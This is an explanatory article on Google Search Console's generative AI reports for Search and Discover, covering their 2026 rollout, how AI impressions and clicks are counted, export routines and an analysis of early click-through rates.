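# Google's reports on how often its AI search features show a site's pages

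## What Google began reporting, and when

Google Search Console is a free tool that shows website owners how their pages appear and perform in Google Search. Since June 2026 it has included two reports on generative AI, one for Search and one for Discover, Google's feed of suggested articles on mobile devices. At first, these reports counted only how often Google's AI features showed links to a site. In December 2026 Google added the number of times people clicked those links. Google had been recording both counts for some time, but had published them only within larger totals, so owners could not see them separately.

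### Impressions and clicks in an AI answer

Suppose someone searches Google for "red wine wool carpet" after a spill. The traditional results page is a list of links, and the person picks one. Today the page may also include an AI Overview, a summary written by an AI model with links to sources. For this search, it might be a paragraph about blotting and cold water. The person can follow one of its links, scroll to the ordinary results, or read the summary and leave without clicking a link.

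The same person could instead ask AI Mode, Google's conversational search. It gives a longer answer, also with links, and takes follow-up questions, such as what to do if the stain is a week old. AI Mode divides a question into subtopics and searches for all of them at once, according to Google's description in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Now Counting AI Mode Clicks, Impressions & Positions* (2025). One question can therefore bring up pages from several sites.

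Discover is a feed of articles that an algorithm chooses without the user typing a search. People see it on Android phones and in the Google app. Google has been adding AI features there too, as the trade news site PPC Land (2026) has described.

Suppose a carpet-cleaning firm has a page about wine stains, and Google links to it in the AI Overview. Each time Google shows someone that link, the firm gains an impression. The rules vary by feature. In Discover, for example, the link has to scroll into view before it counts, as Google's *Generative AI performance report (Discover)* explains. If the person follows the link to the firm's site, that is a click. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions, so a page with 400 impressions and 6 clicks has a rate of 1.5%. An AI impression or AI click is one that happens inside an AI feature.

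In June 2026, Google reported in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion.

### Two years of mixed totals

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024. From the start, it combined their impressions and clicks with those from ordinary links in Search Console's older, overall performance report. According to PPC Land, AI Mode began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers and opened to all US users that May. On 17 June 2025, Google confirmed that AI Mode also counted towards the report's totals. Google told Search Engine Roundtable, a trade site about search engines, that site owners would not be able to separate this data from the rest.

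Glenn Gabe, a search industry analyst, commented "Yikes" and listed what a single figure now included: ordinary blue links, featured snippets (short extracts that Google shows from a page), AI Overviews and AI Mode.

Suppose the wine-stain page had 1,000 impressions and 50 clicks in one month, a click-through rate of 5%, and a year later had 1,600 impressions and 48 clicks, a rate of 3%. The overall report would not have shown which of two things had happened. Perhaps the page held its place in the ordinary results, and AI Overviews added 600 impressions but almost no clicks. Or perhaps it slipped in the ordinary results, and clicks from AI links replaced most of those it lost. The firm has gained some visibility of doubtful value in the first case, but depends on the AI features for its readers in the second.

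A logging error prevented Search Console from reporting impressions accurately from 13 May 2025 until 27 April 2026, according to Google's *Data anomalies in Search Console*, a public log of faults. Clicks were unaffected, but click-through rates were wrong because they depend on impressions. Google warned owners to expect lower impressions after the repair, and PPC Land reported that the error had inflated the counts. Few owners can have known of the error at the time. An owner who saw impressions climb in late 2025 while clicks stayed flat might reasonably have attributed this to AI features, though the error may have caused some of the climb.

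People who worked with the data had been asking for better reporting since the early days of AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Maddening Adventure Of Tracking AI Overviews In Google Search Console* included mock-ups of two options, a filter in the existing report or a separate report like the ones Discover and Google News already had. Google eventually chose the separate report.

Before that, on 15 September 2025, a contributor to Google's help forums wrongly announced that Search Console had gained a filter for AI Overviews, and posted a screenshot of it. The contributor was a Platinum Product Expert, a rank Google gives to experienced forum members, and the news spread quickly among search consultants (PPC Land, 2025). John Mueller, a senior search analyst at Google, replied the same day that no such filter existed and that the screenshot was fake. The contributor withdrew the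 post and apologised. Search Engine Roundtable's *No, Google Search Console Did Not Add An AI Overviews Filter* (2025) remarked that Google had no plans to be open about how AI features performed for site owners.

That still fairly described what site owners could see in May 2026, when Search Engine Journal, another trade publication, noted that Search Console did not report clicks from AI Overviews, AI Mode and traditional search separately. The first AI reports appeared the following month, but they did not include clicks.

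### From a UK test to every site

Google announced the AI reports on 3 June 2026. They counted impressions by page, country and date, and the Search report also broke them down by device type. They did not include clicks or the searches that led to impressions. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) says the same impressions remained in the overall report, so a site owner who adds the two together counts the AI impressions twice.

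Google first gave the reports to a subset of website owners in the UK. Its announcement for developers mentioned only "a subset of websites", but its companion post of the same day specified the UK. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) wrote that only addresses ending in .co.uk seemed to qualify, but Google did not confirm this. The companion post also introduced a setting that lets owners keep their sites out of the AI features.

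The choice of country had a legal background. On the same day, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed a binding requirement on Google to give publishers figures of this kind (PPC Land, 2026). Publishers and search consultants had been asking for such figures for about two years.

Google's announcement doesn't give a start date for the data. On 3 June, Search Engine Roundtable reported that the figures seemed to start on 18 May 2026. *AI search data is in Search Console now*, a blog post from the same month, gives that date without qualification, but it is weak confirmation because its writer had not yet been able to open the reports and relied on what others had published. The date is probably right for the sites in the first test, but nobody writing in June could have known whether it would hold for sites that joined later. Owners can check the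 start date for their own sites by finding the earliest day in the report. If 18 May is right, the AI data begin after Google fixed the long-running fault in impressions.

Access then widened faster than some observers had expected. On 23 June, people who manage websites in India began posting screenshots of the reports, and others soon said they saw them for sites in the United States and Switzerland. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) collected the posts. Mueller said that Google was releasing the reports "incrementally" and reviewing feedback as it went. Barry Schwartz, who founded Search Engine Roundtable, received access for that site on 9 July.

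By early August the reports had reached many sites, but not all. On 11 August Schwartz checked around 25 properties (a property is a site, or part of one, that an owner has registered in Search Console), found the AI reports in every one, and wrote that they seemed to be live for everybody. Some owners objected that they still had no reports, and Mueller agreed on Reddit that "it's not yet every domain". He added that Google displays the reports only where there is enough data to fill them. Schwartz added the correction to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More* (2026). In mid-August, an owner with no report therefore couldn't tell whether Google had not yet reached the site or the site rarely appeared in AI features.

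Those who did have access soon encountered a logging error, which lowered the AI impressions in the Search report for 13 to 17 August. Google restored the missing data on 21 August, according to its log of anomalies. The log also lists one-day losses in the Discover AI report, on 24 June and 13 August, with no mention of a repair. A dip in a site's Discover figures on either day is not evidence that readers' behaviour changed.

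Google released the reports to all sites on 31 August 2026, adding a note to its June announcement that all websites worldwide now had them. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Console AI Reports Rolled Out Worldwide* (2026) pointed out that the help pages still described a partial rollout. Schwartz, after his experience earlier in the month, began *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live* (2026) with "For real this time" and repeated that a site with too little data might still see no report.

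August is often given as the month the AI reports started because many owners outside the UK first saw them in July or August, the mistaken news of a full release dates from 11 August, and Google's statement that every site had them is dated 31 August. The reports did become generally available in August, but they launched on 3 June, and their data probably start about two weeks before that.

On 1 December 2026, Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to both AI reports, which already showed impressions. Mrinalini Loew, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as Google's general manager of search ecosystem, announced the change in *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (2026). *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google describing the release as starting that day for sites globally. Google had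 until 3 December to supply click data to UK publishers. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) had reported in November that some of those publishers were delaying decisions until they had the data.

Google announced two more additions in the same post. Query groups will gather similar searches under a topic instead of listing them individually, and AI impression share is a new measure of a site's visibility. Neither was available yet when Google began reporting clicks, according to Southern (2026), in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*.

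The click figures also include data from before their release. On 1 December itself, Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, compared click-through rates between two earlier periods for several sites. An owner who first opens the reports in December can therefore see earlier data too.

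## How an AI impression is counted

A site gains an AI impression when Google shows someone a link to it inside an AI feature, according to *Generative AI performance report (Search)*, Google's help page for the Search report. Google kept that definition when it added clicks in December 2026; Schwartz quotes the updated help text.

Under the definition, a site gains an impression only if the AI answer links to it. If an AI Overview recommends a carpet-cleaning firm by name or repeats advice from its website, but doesn't link to that website, the firm gains no impression. If the answer links to the firm's entry on a review site instead, the review site gets the impression. Google also describes these impressions as "organic", meaning unpaid, so the firm's advertisements don't add to them.

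### When Google treats a link as shown

Google's help page *What are impressions, position, and clicks?*, which covers every kind of result, says an impression means that a person has seen a link "or potentially seen" it. An ordinary link gains an impression when its page of results loads, even if the person never scrolls down to it. A link on the second page of results gains one only if the person opens that page.

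A link in an AI Overview gets an impression only if the person scrolls to it or expands the section that hides it, a stricter condition than for ordinary links. Someone who reads the first two lines of a collapsed overview and moves on creates no impressions for the links further down. An AI impression is therefore better evidence than an ordinary one that the link was on someone's screen. An ordinary link near the bottom of the page gets impressions from people who never saw it, which lowers its click-through rate. This is mostly not a problem for links in AI Overviews.

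Google's rules are less clear when the overview sits partway down the results page. For a carousel, a row of items that scrolls sideways, Google requires the person to scroll to the item within the row, but the row itself doesn't have to be in view. Google doesn't give this detail for AI Overviews. The plain reading is that the link has to be visible on the screen. The uncertainty probably affects few impressions, since the search software company Ahrefs found only 8.64% of AI Overviews outside the top position in a 2025 analysis of 10 million results pages, according to PPC Land.

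In AI Mode, Google treats a follow-up question as a new search. Links in the new answer get new impressions, even if they also appeared in the previous answer. A page can therefore get five impressions from a conversation of five questions. Google gives no indication in its help pages that it separately counts the background searches AI Mode runs for each subtopic.

Google has been vaguer about scrolling in AI Mode than in AI Overviews. When it began including AI Mode in Search Console's totals in June 2025, it wrote "Standard impression rules apply", as Search Engine Roundtable reported, but left out the sentence about scrolling that appears with the AI Overviews rule. PPC Land took the scrolling condition to cover AI Mode too. That may be right, but the standard rules require scrolling for only some kinds of result, so a site owner can't be sure whether a link at the bottom of a long AI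 Mode answer counts when the answer loads or only when the person scrolls to it.

Google doesn't record impressions or clicks for links that start another Google search, which it calls query refinements. In April 2025, a Google spokesperson told Search Engine Roundtable that the company had linked some terms in AI Overviews to its own search results. If an overview about wine stains links the words "white vinegar" to a Google search, no site gets an impression for that link, but sites that appear in the results of the new search get impressions as usual. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Have More Links, But Not All Reach The Web*, notes that Google describes several link displays inside AI Overviews, with different destinations. The number of links in an overview is therefore not a reliable measure of how many impressions it can produce.

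Google also leaves out experiments in Search Labs, its programme for trying features still in development, so a site can appear in an experimental AI answer without Search Console recording it. Google expects the Search report to cover more features, and warns that its counting rules, including those on visibility, may change. Either change could suddenly raise a site's AI impressions even if Google links to the site no more often than before.

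### Hidden links, icons and duplicates

Soon after the AI reports launched, Nicola Agius, director of SEO (search engine optimisation) and Discover at the newspaper publisher Reach, asked Mueller four questions about impressions on the social network Bluesky. Search Engine Roundtable (2026) published the exchange on 25 June:

- Do total impressions include AI impressions?
- Does a site gain an impression if its icon appears on a combined card in the main feed, but its article does not?
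- Does it gain one if Google has grouped its article in a cluster and its icon does not appear in the main feed?
- Do total impressions include posts on X?

Mueller replied that an impression depends on Google showing a link to the site in AI Overviews or AI Mode. If a person has to "activate" something to see a link, the link counts only after they do. On 1 July Ann Smarty, who works in search marketing, asked him whether every link behind a "Show more" button would count as an impression. He again said that a link counts when Google shows it, for example after someone clicks to expand the list.

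A link behind a button gains an impression only when someone presses the button. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Explains How AI Search Impressions Get Counted* points out that the figures can therefore look low to an owner who has seen the site in many AI answers. If Google cites a page in 1,000 answers, always behind a button that one person in twenty presses, the page gains about 50 impressions, and the report has no figure for the other 950 answers.

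Mueller didn't know whether Google would link a favicon, the small site icon it places beside or inside an answer, when the icon appears on its own. He said the icon counts if it leads to a page on the site, which owners can check by clicking it. If it only opens a card with a link inside, that link should count instead, once it is visible.

Mueller's answer referred only to AI Overviews and AI Mode, but Agius's mentions of a "main feed" and a "cluster" suggest he was also asking about Discover, where Google groups articles on cards. Search Engine Journal interpreted the answer to mean that impressions in Discover also depend on a link to a page, not on the presence of a brand. That fits Google's written rule for Discover, which requires a visible link, though the rule doesn't mention combined cards or clusters.

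Mueller didn't address posts on X. Google had already confirmed in its launch announcement that total impressions include AI impressions.

Mueller also said that when a page appears twice in the same results, once in the AI Overview and once as an ordinary link, Search Console records one impression. He gave this answer in January 2026, more than four months before the AI reports existed, so it describes the overall report. Mark Williams-Cook, a director at the search agency Candour, published the answer on LinkedIn. He had expected two impressions because Google used to count some special elements, such as boxes of tweets, separately. PPC Land observed that outsiders would struggle to test the rule because they would need to control exactly which results Google displayed.

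The January answer fits the newer reports. If the wine-stain page appears in both places and the person sees the link in the overview, the page should gain one impression in the overall report and one in the AI report for the same search. If the person never expands the overview, the page should still gain its ordinary impression but no AI impression. Google hasn't described either case for the AI reports. If this reading is correct, subtracting AI impressions from the overall total does not give the number of times the ordinary link appeared.

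An AI impression also does not show how prominent a link was. A link in the opening sentence of an overview counts the same as one on the last card, provided the person sees both. Google assigns a single position to the whole overview, and Mueller said in September 2026 that the AI report does not separate position out. According to Search Engine Roundtable, he told Reddit users that position was hard to calculate for these features "in a way that makes it useful" and asked for suggestions.

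### Counting by property and by page

The Search AI report has a chart at the top and a table below, and Google does not always count impressions the same way in both. In the chart, Google counts by property, so the total rises by only one however many links to the property a person sees in one AI answer. In the table of pages, it counts by page, so each page that the person sees a link to gains one impression, even if the answer links to that page several times.

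Google's general help page illustrates this with an information card, the kind shown beside search results, that links to five pages of one site. The card produces one impression when counted by property and five when counted by page, even though it has both a text link and an image link to some of the pages.

In the tables by country, device and date, Google counts by property, as in the chart. Only the page table uses the other method, and its rows can add up to more than the chart total without any error in the data. (They can also add up to less, because the table has a row limit.)

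The count also depends on how a site is divided into properties. If a firm has registered its shop and its blog as separate properties and one AI answer links to both, each property's chart gains one impression. An agency that adds the two charts together will report two impressions for that answer, whereas a property covering the whole site would show one.

A conversation in AI Mode shows how the rules combine. Someone asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet. The answer cites three pages from the carpet-cleaning firm's site: its guide to wine stains, its guide to wool care and its price list. The links to the two guides are visible, but the link to the price list is behind a "Show more" button, which the person doesn't press. The person then asks what to do if the stain is a week old, and the new answer links to the wine-stain guide again.

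| | Chart total | Wine-stain guide | Wool-care guide | Price list | Sum of page rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Follow-up answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Whole conversation** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **0** | **3** |
| Whole conversation, if the person presses "Show more" | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Pressing the button gives the price list an impression, but the chart total stays at two because the firm already has its one impression for that answer. Pressing it would change the total only if the firm had no other link in the answer.

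When an owner filters the report by web address, Google switches the chart to counting by page. If the firm applies a filter that matches all three pages, the chart total for the original conversation rises from two to three, even though the filter adds no data. An owner who compares a filtered chart with an unfiltered one may mistake the increase for a difference in performance.

The counting method also changes click-through rates. Suppose the person clicks through to the wine-stain guide once during the conversation and doesn't press "Show more". The chart shows one click from two impressions, a rate of 50%. Adding up the rows of the page table gives one click from three impressions, or 33%. The chart is the better source for the site as a whole, because the sum of the page rows counts some answers more than once.

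Google usually assigns the data for a page to its canonical URL, the address it picks to represent all versions of the page. If the wine-stain guide has separate addresses for phones and desktop computers, their impressions normally appear together under one of them. Google may even combine the impressions of different language versions. An address can therefore be missing from the table even though people saw links to it.

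### The rules for Discover

In Discover, a link must scroll into view to count, whether it is on a standard card or in a carousel within the feed. Google counts one impression per result per session, so scrolling past a card and returning to it in the same session adds only one. The help page does not define how long a session lasts.

Google counts each Discover result separately, even when several belong to the same property. If a person sees AI results for two articles from the same newspaper in one Discover list, the newspaper gains two impressions in the chart and two in the page table. Two links to the newspaper in one AI Overview would add only one impression to the Search chart. Because the two AI reports count impressions differently, a publisher with equal totals in both has not necessarily had equal exposure.

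The page table for Discover lists the canonical URL of the page that supplied the information, which may not be the page that opens when someone taps the result. Suppose a newspaper has separate desktop and mobile sites, and Google has chosen the desktop address of an article as canonical. A reader who taps the result may arrive at the mobile version, but Google counts the impression for the desktop address. If the newspaper has registered only its mobile site as a property, the article will not appear in that property's table.

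The daily figures in a small publisher's Discover chart may not add up to the chart's total. Google can omit a day's value if it falls below a threshold, but still includes those impressions in the total for the period. A gap in the chart may therefore mean few impressions that day rather than none.

### Why a live search gives a different picture

Site owners often check their visibility by running a search and looking for their site in the answer. What they see can differ considerably from what Google counts, partly because the links in an AI Overview can change. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Link Placement Makes Search Console Tracking Tricky* (2025) reported that clicking a link icon in the text changes the citation cards (small panels that name and link to sources) at the side of the overview. Running the same search a minute later may also bring up different cards.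 The article included an example from Patrick Stox, a search specialist, in which cards for two food sites swapped places as he interacted with the overview.

Suppose people search for help with a wine stain 1,000 times in a month, and each search produces an AI Overview. In 300 of them, the carpet-cleaning firm's card is visible from the start. In another 200, the card appears only if the person clicks an icon, and 20 people do. The firm gets 320 AI impressions. If its owner runs the search once, 320 may seem far too low if the card appears, or hard to explain if the owner gets one of the 500 overviews without it.

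Owners checking their own visibility are also likely to expand the whole overview, press "Show more" and click one icon after another, looking for their own name. Each step reveals links that most people never see, so even a careful check tends to overstate how often a link is displayed. Repeating the search several times gives a better idea of which pages Google cites, but it doesn't show how many people open the hidden parts of the answer.

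Google has not explained how it counts a card that disappears and then returns during the same search. Under its general rule, scrolling away from a link and back does not add a second impression, and it would make sense to count a returning card the same way.

An owner looking for the impression from a test may also look under the wrong date, because Google records dates in Pacific Time. A search made in London at 7 a.m. on a Tuesday appears in the report under Monday.

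## Opening, filtering and exporting the reports

To open the AI report for Search, an owner picks a property in Search Console, then clicks Performance and Generative AI. Sanchez (2026) gives this path in *Search Console AI Clicks* and reproduces the report of one client of his web agency, BlakSheep Creative. The report shows clicks, impressions and average click-through rate over three months. A chart at the top of the page plots these figures, and a table below breaks them down. Tabs above the table change the breakdown. The AI features in Discover have their own report with much the same layout.

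If a site owner can't find one of the reports, the site probably has too little data. Mueller explained in August that Google shows the AI reports only where it has enough data. Google also applies this rule to the older Discover report, according to *Performance report (Search results)*, its help page for the overall report. A carpet-cleaning firm that rarely publishes articles may well have an AI report for Search but not one for Discover.

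The owner may also have opened the wrong property, since Google assigns a page's data to its canonical URL, which may belong to another property. Or a colleague may have used the opt-out control, which keeps a site out of the AI features, in which case new AI impressions should stop.

### Breakdowns, dates and filters

Google's help pages list four breakdowns for Search and three for Discover.

| Breakdown | Search report | Discover report |
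|---|---|---|
| Pages | The address the AI feature links to, after any redirects | The canonical URL of the page that supplied the information |
| Countries | Where the person searched | Where the person saw the content |
| Dates | Days, weeks or months | Days, weeks or months |
| Devices | Desktop, tablet or mobile | Not available |

Evolv Agency's *Google's New Search Console AI Reporting* also lists an hourly view. Hourly figures might help a newspaper follow a story over an afternoon, but on most sites they will be too small to mean much. Weekly figures are usually easier to read than daily ones because they even out the difference between weekdays and weekends. The first or last week or month in a chart may be incomplete, which can look like a sudden fall.

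Both reports use Pacific Time, so a calendar month in either report normally begins at 8 a.m. London time on the first day of the month. In the Search report, a dotted line marks preliminary data, which may change over the next few hours because Google is still collecting it. An owner who wants to keep the figures should choose a period that ends before the dotted line starts.

Choosing a different tab changes only the table. Filtering by web address also changes the chart, because Google then counts impressions by page. Wilson-Beales recommends this filter for looking at one section or folder of a site, such as news or reviews, but the owner should remove it before writing down a total for the whole site.

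The Search report adds AI Overviews and AI Mode together, and no tab or filter separates them. The lack of a breakdown is now disputed in the UK. If the carpet-cleaning firm's AI impressions rise from 320 to 500 in a month, its owner can't tell whether Google linked to the firm in more overviews or a few people asked AI Mode a lot of follow-up questions.

### Clicks, query groups and impression share

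Of the four additions Google announced on 1 December 2026, AI clicks and click-through rates went live that day in both AI reports, for sites worldwide. Sanchez found about three months of click history in his clients' accounts, but the overall report shows three months by default, so the click data may go back further. An owner can check by selecting a longer date range.

According to Southern, query groups and AI impression share were not yet available on 1 December. Sanchez described both in the present tense five days later. Some sites may have had them by then, or he may have been relying on Google's announcement.

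Query groups gather similar searches under one topic. They are meant to show site owners what people were searching for when their site appeared in an AI feature. Schwartz wrote that both AI reports would get the new data, but query groups make little sense for Discover, where people don't type a search.

Google said it groups the searches for privacy reasons, because many of the questions people ask its AI features are unique and so can't be published individually. A long question about a wine stain might mention a landlord, a street and a moving date, which could identify the person who asked it. If the report shows only the topic "removing wine stains", readers learn almost nothing about that person.

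Google had already added query groups to another part of Search Console in October 2025: the Insights report, which gives a simplified summary of a site's performance. Search Engine Roundtable's *Query Groups Report Comes To Google Search Console Insights* (2025) quotes Google as saying that it forms the groups using AI and that they may change over time. Only sites with a large volume of searches get them. According to Google's *Insights report*, other sites see a plain list of searches, and some searches may remain ungrouped even for large sites.

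In the Insights report, Google names each group after its best-performing search and adds up the clicks from every search in it. Suppose the carpet-cleaning firm gets 40 clicks from "red wine carpet", 25 from "wine stain wool rug" and 15 from "get wine out of carpet". If Google groups the three, it names the group "red wine carpet" and shows 80 clicks. The owner sees a few example searches and can click the group to open the full list in the overall report.

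The new groups can't work in quite the same way, because a full list of a group's searches would expose the individual searches that Google says it must withhold. Naming a group after a real search could also expose that search if it was unusual. Google may well still use AI to find similar searches, so the groups may still change. If "red wine carpet" falls from 80 clicks to 55 the next month, the firm may have lost readers, or Google may have moved "wine stain wool rug" to another group.

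Google reports AI impression share, the new measure of visibility, in bands of 20 percentage points, apparently for each topic, according to Sanchez. A site's share could therefore rise from 21% to 39% without any visible change, then move up a band after gaining two more points.

Sanchez does not say which two numbers Google divides to get AI impression share. In Google Ads, impression share is the number of impressions an ad received divided by the number it could have received. By analogy, AI impression share would be a site's AI impressions divided by the number available, which could be counted in more than one way.

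Suppose people see 1,000 AI answers about wine stains in a month, and the answers contain 4,000 links in all, 320 of them to the carpet-cleaning firm. The firm's share is 32%, in the second-lowest band, if Google divides by the number of answers, but 8%, in the lowest band, if it divides by the number of links. An owner should check the definition in Search Console before quoting the figure or setting a target for it.

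Older advice can add to the confusion. Evolv Agency told site owners to watch whether their "AI impression share" was growing from week to week, but the reports contained only counts of impressions at the time, so the agency can't have meant Google's new measure.

### Limits and known errors

The tables in both reports stop at 1,000 rows. A carpet-cleaning firm's site won't reach that limit, but a newspaper may have several thousand pages with AI impressions. The chart total still includes the pages missing from the table, so the limit lowers the sum of the page rows relative to the chart, although in the Search report counting by page raises that sum.

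These two effects can cancel out. Suppose a newspaper's chart shows 50,000 impressions. A complete page table would add up to 58,000, because some answers link to two or more of its articles, but the table omits pages beyond the first 1,000, which account for 8,000 of those impressions. The visible rows then add up to 50,000, so the table looks complete even though most of the pages may be missing. The number of rows is a safer check than their total. If there are exactly 1,000, the table has probably been cut short, and filtering by one folder at a time should reveal more pages.

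Where Search Console has no value to show, it displays a tilde or a dash, which becomes a zero in the exported file. Google warns about this for both reports. A page with no impressions on a given day has no click-through rate, because clicks can't be divided by zero, but a spreadsheet will treat the rate as 0%. If the page's rates on the two previous days were 4% and 2%, the spreadsheet will give a three-day average of 2% instead of 3%. Dividing total clicks by total impressions avoids this error and gives more weight to days with more impressions.

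Zeros in the impressions column are harder to interpret, because a zero in the file can mean either no impressions or a missing value. This matters most for small sites in Discover, where the chart can omit days with few impressions. The owner should copy the total from the screen instead of adding up the daily figures.

Owners also have to export the AI figures themselves, because the Search Console API, which other software uses to collect data, did not include AI impressions and clicks when Wilson-Beales checked on 1 December. Dashboards and paid tools that depend on the API therefore can't separate out the AI figures, although the overall Search totals they collect include them. Google has not explained the omission. When site owners asked for the Insights query groups in the API in 2025, Mueller said it was "a bit soon" and that he preferred to wait until Google was sure a feature would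 last, Search Engine Roundtable reported. The same caution may explain the delay with the AI reports.

Logging errors at Google on 24 June and 13 August 2026 lowered impressions in the Discover AI report, and clicks and impressions in the older Discover report, so each error appears as a one-day fall in both reports. Google mentions only impressions for the AI report because that report had no clicks at the time. Any AI clicks now shown for those days are probably too low as well.

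On 21 August, Google repaired the Search AI data for 13 to 17 August. Files exported before the repair still contain the low figures, so owners who have one need to download the data again to get the corrected figures.

It is also unclear whether the older Discover totals include the data in the Discover AI report. Google said at launch that the overall report includes the AI data, but Wilson-Beales points out that Google's help pages don't specify whether this applies to the main Discover totals, and advises site owners not to add or subtract the two sets of figures. The relationship is clearer for Search, where the AI report draws on the overall report's "Web" search type, which excludes image, video and news searches.

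### Saving the data each month

Search Console's overall report goes back 16 months, and Google applies the same limit to the AI reports. Data from May 2026 will therefore start to disappear in September 2027. An owner who wants a longer record has to build one by hand, and could start by saving every month since May 2026. After that, a short routine in the first week of each month is enough:

1. Read Google's log of data anomalies and note any errors that affect the previous month. Google removes old entries, so the note should stay with the saved data.
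2. Open the Search AI report, remove all filters and select the whole of the previous month. If part of the line is dotted, wait a day or two.
3. Copy the total clicks, impressions and click-through rate from the chart, and take a screenshot of the page.
4. Export the data and check that the file covers pages, countries, dates and devices. If a breakdown is missing, select its tab and export again.
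5. If the page table has 1,000 rows, filter by each main folder and export those tables separately. Keep the folder totals apart from the site total, because Google counts them differently.
6. Do the same for the Discover AI report, which has no device breakdown.
7. Export the overall report for the same dates, with the search type set to "Web", and the older Discover report if the site has one.
8. Put the property, the report, the period and the date of export in each file name. Keep the original files unchanged, and correct false zeros only in a copy.

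## What the first click-through rates show

Google released its click data on 1 December 2026. In its summary, Loew wrote that 50% of sites that get daily impressions in Google's Search AI features have a higher click-through rate there than from "Search overall". Within a week, several people who work in search had compared this with the sites whose data they could see. Some found higher click-through rates in AI features than in Search overall, and others found far lower ones.

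Much of the disagreement comes from how people count. Google counted sites, giving each equal weight. One early check got its very low rate by adding up the impressions and clicks of ten sites, one of which is far bigger than the rest.

### What Google's 50% figure means

In Google's figure, a carpet-cleaning firm with 20 AI impressions a day counts as much as an encyclopedia with 20 million. The figure doesn't show how much higher the rate is at the sites that do better, or how many clicks those sites get. The half with a higher rate could be mostly small sites that together receive a tiny share of all AI clicks, or it could include many of the largest sites.

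If half the sites have a higher rate in AI features, the other half have a lower rate or the same one. That is roughly the split to expect if AI features made no difference to a typical site and chance decided which of its two rates was higher. Google is therefore claiming only that AI features do about as well as Search overall at the typical site.

For many small sites, chance probably decides whether the AI click-through rate is above or below the overall rate. A site can have AI impressions every day and still get only ten a day, or about 300 a month. If people click 1% of the time, the site averages three AI clicks a month, but it could easily get one in November and five in December. Its AI rate might then be below its overall rate in November and above it in December, even though nothing about the site or its readers had changed.

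"Search overall" most naturally means the total in the overall report, which Google confirmed in June includes the AI features. Google is therefore comparing the AI features with a total that includes them, which makes differences look smaller but does not by itself turn a higher rate into a lower one. If a site has a click-through rate of 3% in AI features and 1% everywhere else, with half its impressions from each, its overall rate is 2%. The comparison then shows a gap of one percentage point, although the gap between AI features and everything else is two.

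Two of Google's counting rules can do that, and they work in opposite directions. Under one, a page that appears twice in the same results gets a single impression in the overall report. Suppose 1,000 people search for help with a wine stain and the firm's guide appears among the ordinary links every time. Twenty people click it, a rate of 2%. In 500 of those searches, the person also sees a link to the guide in an AI Overview, and 11 people click that link, a rate of 2.2%. The overall report would show 31 clicks from 1,000 impressions, or 3.1%. The firm would see an AI rate below its overall rate, even though the AI link had a slightly higher click-through rate than the ordinary one.

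The other rule favours AI features because it lowers the reported click-through rate of ordinary links. Google counts an impression for an ordinary link, unlike one in an AI Overview, even if the person never scrolls to it. If only 600 of the 1,000 people scrolled far enough to see the ordinary link, 3.3% of those who saw it clicked, but Google reports 2%. Owners can't tell from the reports which of the two rules affects their site more.

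In the same announcement, Google also said its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week", as Schwartz quotes it. Nick Fox of Google had made that claim in July, and Southern (2026) objected in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that nobody outside the company could check it. Outsiders still can't check it with the new reports, because each owner sees only their own sites. The number is also smaller than it sounds for a service of Google's size. If "billions" meant two billion, the 2.5 billion people who use AI Overviews each month would average less than one click a week. A click-through rate can't be calculated from the figure without the number of impressions.

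### Ten sites with 165 million impressions

*Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026), published the day after the release, gives the most detailed early figures. It covers the AI reports of ten sites (Schwartz also writes "over 10"), which together had about 165 million AI impressions and 250,000 AI clicks. Dividing total clicks by total impressions gives a click-through rate of 0.15%, or about one click for every 660 impressions.

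Few of the ten sites had a rate close to that. The lowest rate was 0.09% and the highest was 4.74%, about 53 times as much. The next two highest were 4.23% and 3.58%, and five sites were below 1%.

The pooled rate is so low because one site had 92.8% of all the impressions. It had only 68.5% of the clicks. Schwartz doesn't give its click-through rate, but his percentages are enough to work it out:

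| | AI impressions | AI clicks | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 153.1 million | 171,000 | 0.11% |
| Other nine sites together | 11.9 million | 79,000 | 0.66% |
| **All ten sites** | **165 million** | **250,000** | **0.15%** |

Leaving out one site raises the pooled rate from 0.15% to 0.66%. The bigger sites among the other nine still dominate that average. The three sites with the highest rates, all 3.58% or above, had at most about 2.2 million impressions between them, because more impressions would have brought more clicks than all nine sites received. They account for at most 1.3% of the impressions in the sample, so they hardly affect the pooled rate.

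The simple average of the ten rates, which counts each site equally, is at least 1.5%, ten times the pooled rate. The three highest rates add up to 12.55 percentage points, two more are at least 1% each, and the other five are at least 0.09% each.

Both averages are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled rate is the chance that an AI impression picked at random from the 165 million led to a click. The simple average counts each of the ten sites equally. Someone estimating how many clicks Google's AI features send out in total would want a pooled rate from a much better sample, but that rate is of little use to the owner of a small site.

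A site with a low click-through rate can still get a lot of traffic. The largest site's rate of 0.11% is among the lowest of the ten, yet it received more than twice as many AI clicks as the other nine combined.

### How the low rate and Google's figure can both be true

Schwartz's ten rates can't confirm or refute Google's statement, because he doesn't give the same sites' overall rates. A site with a 0.09% rate in AI features might have an even lower rate overall, and a site with a 4.74% rate might have an overall rate of 8%.

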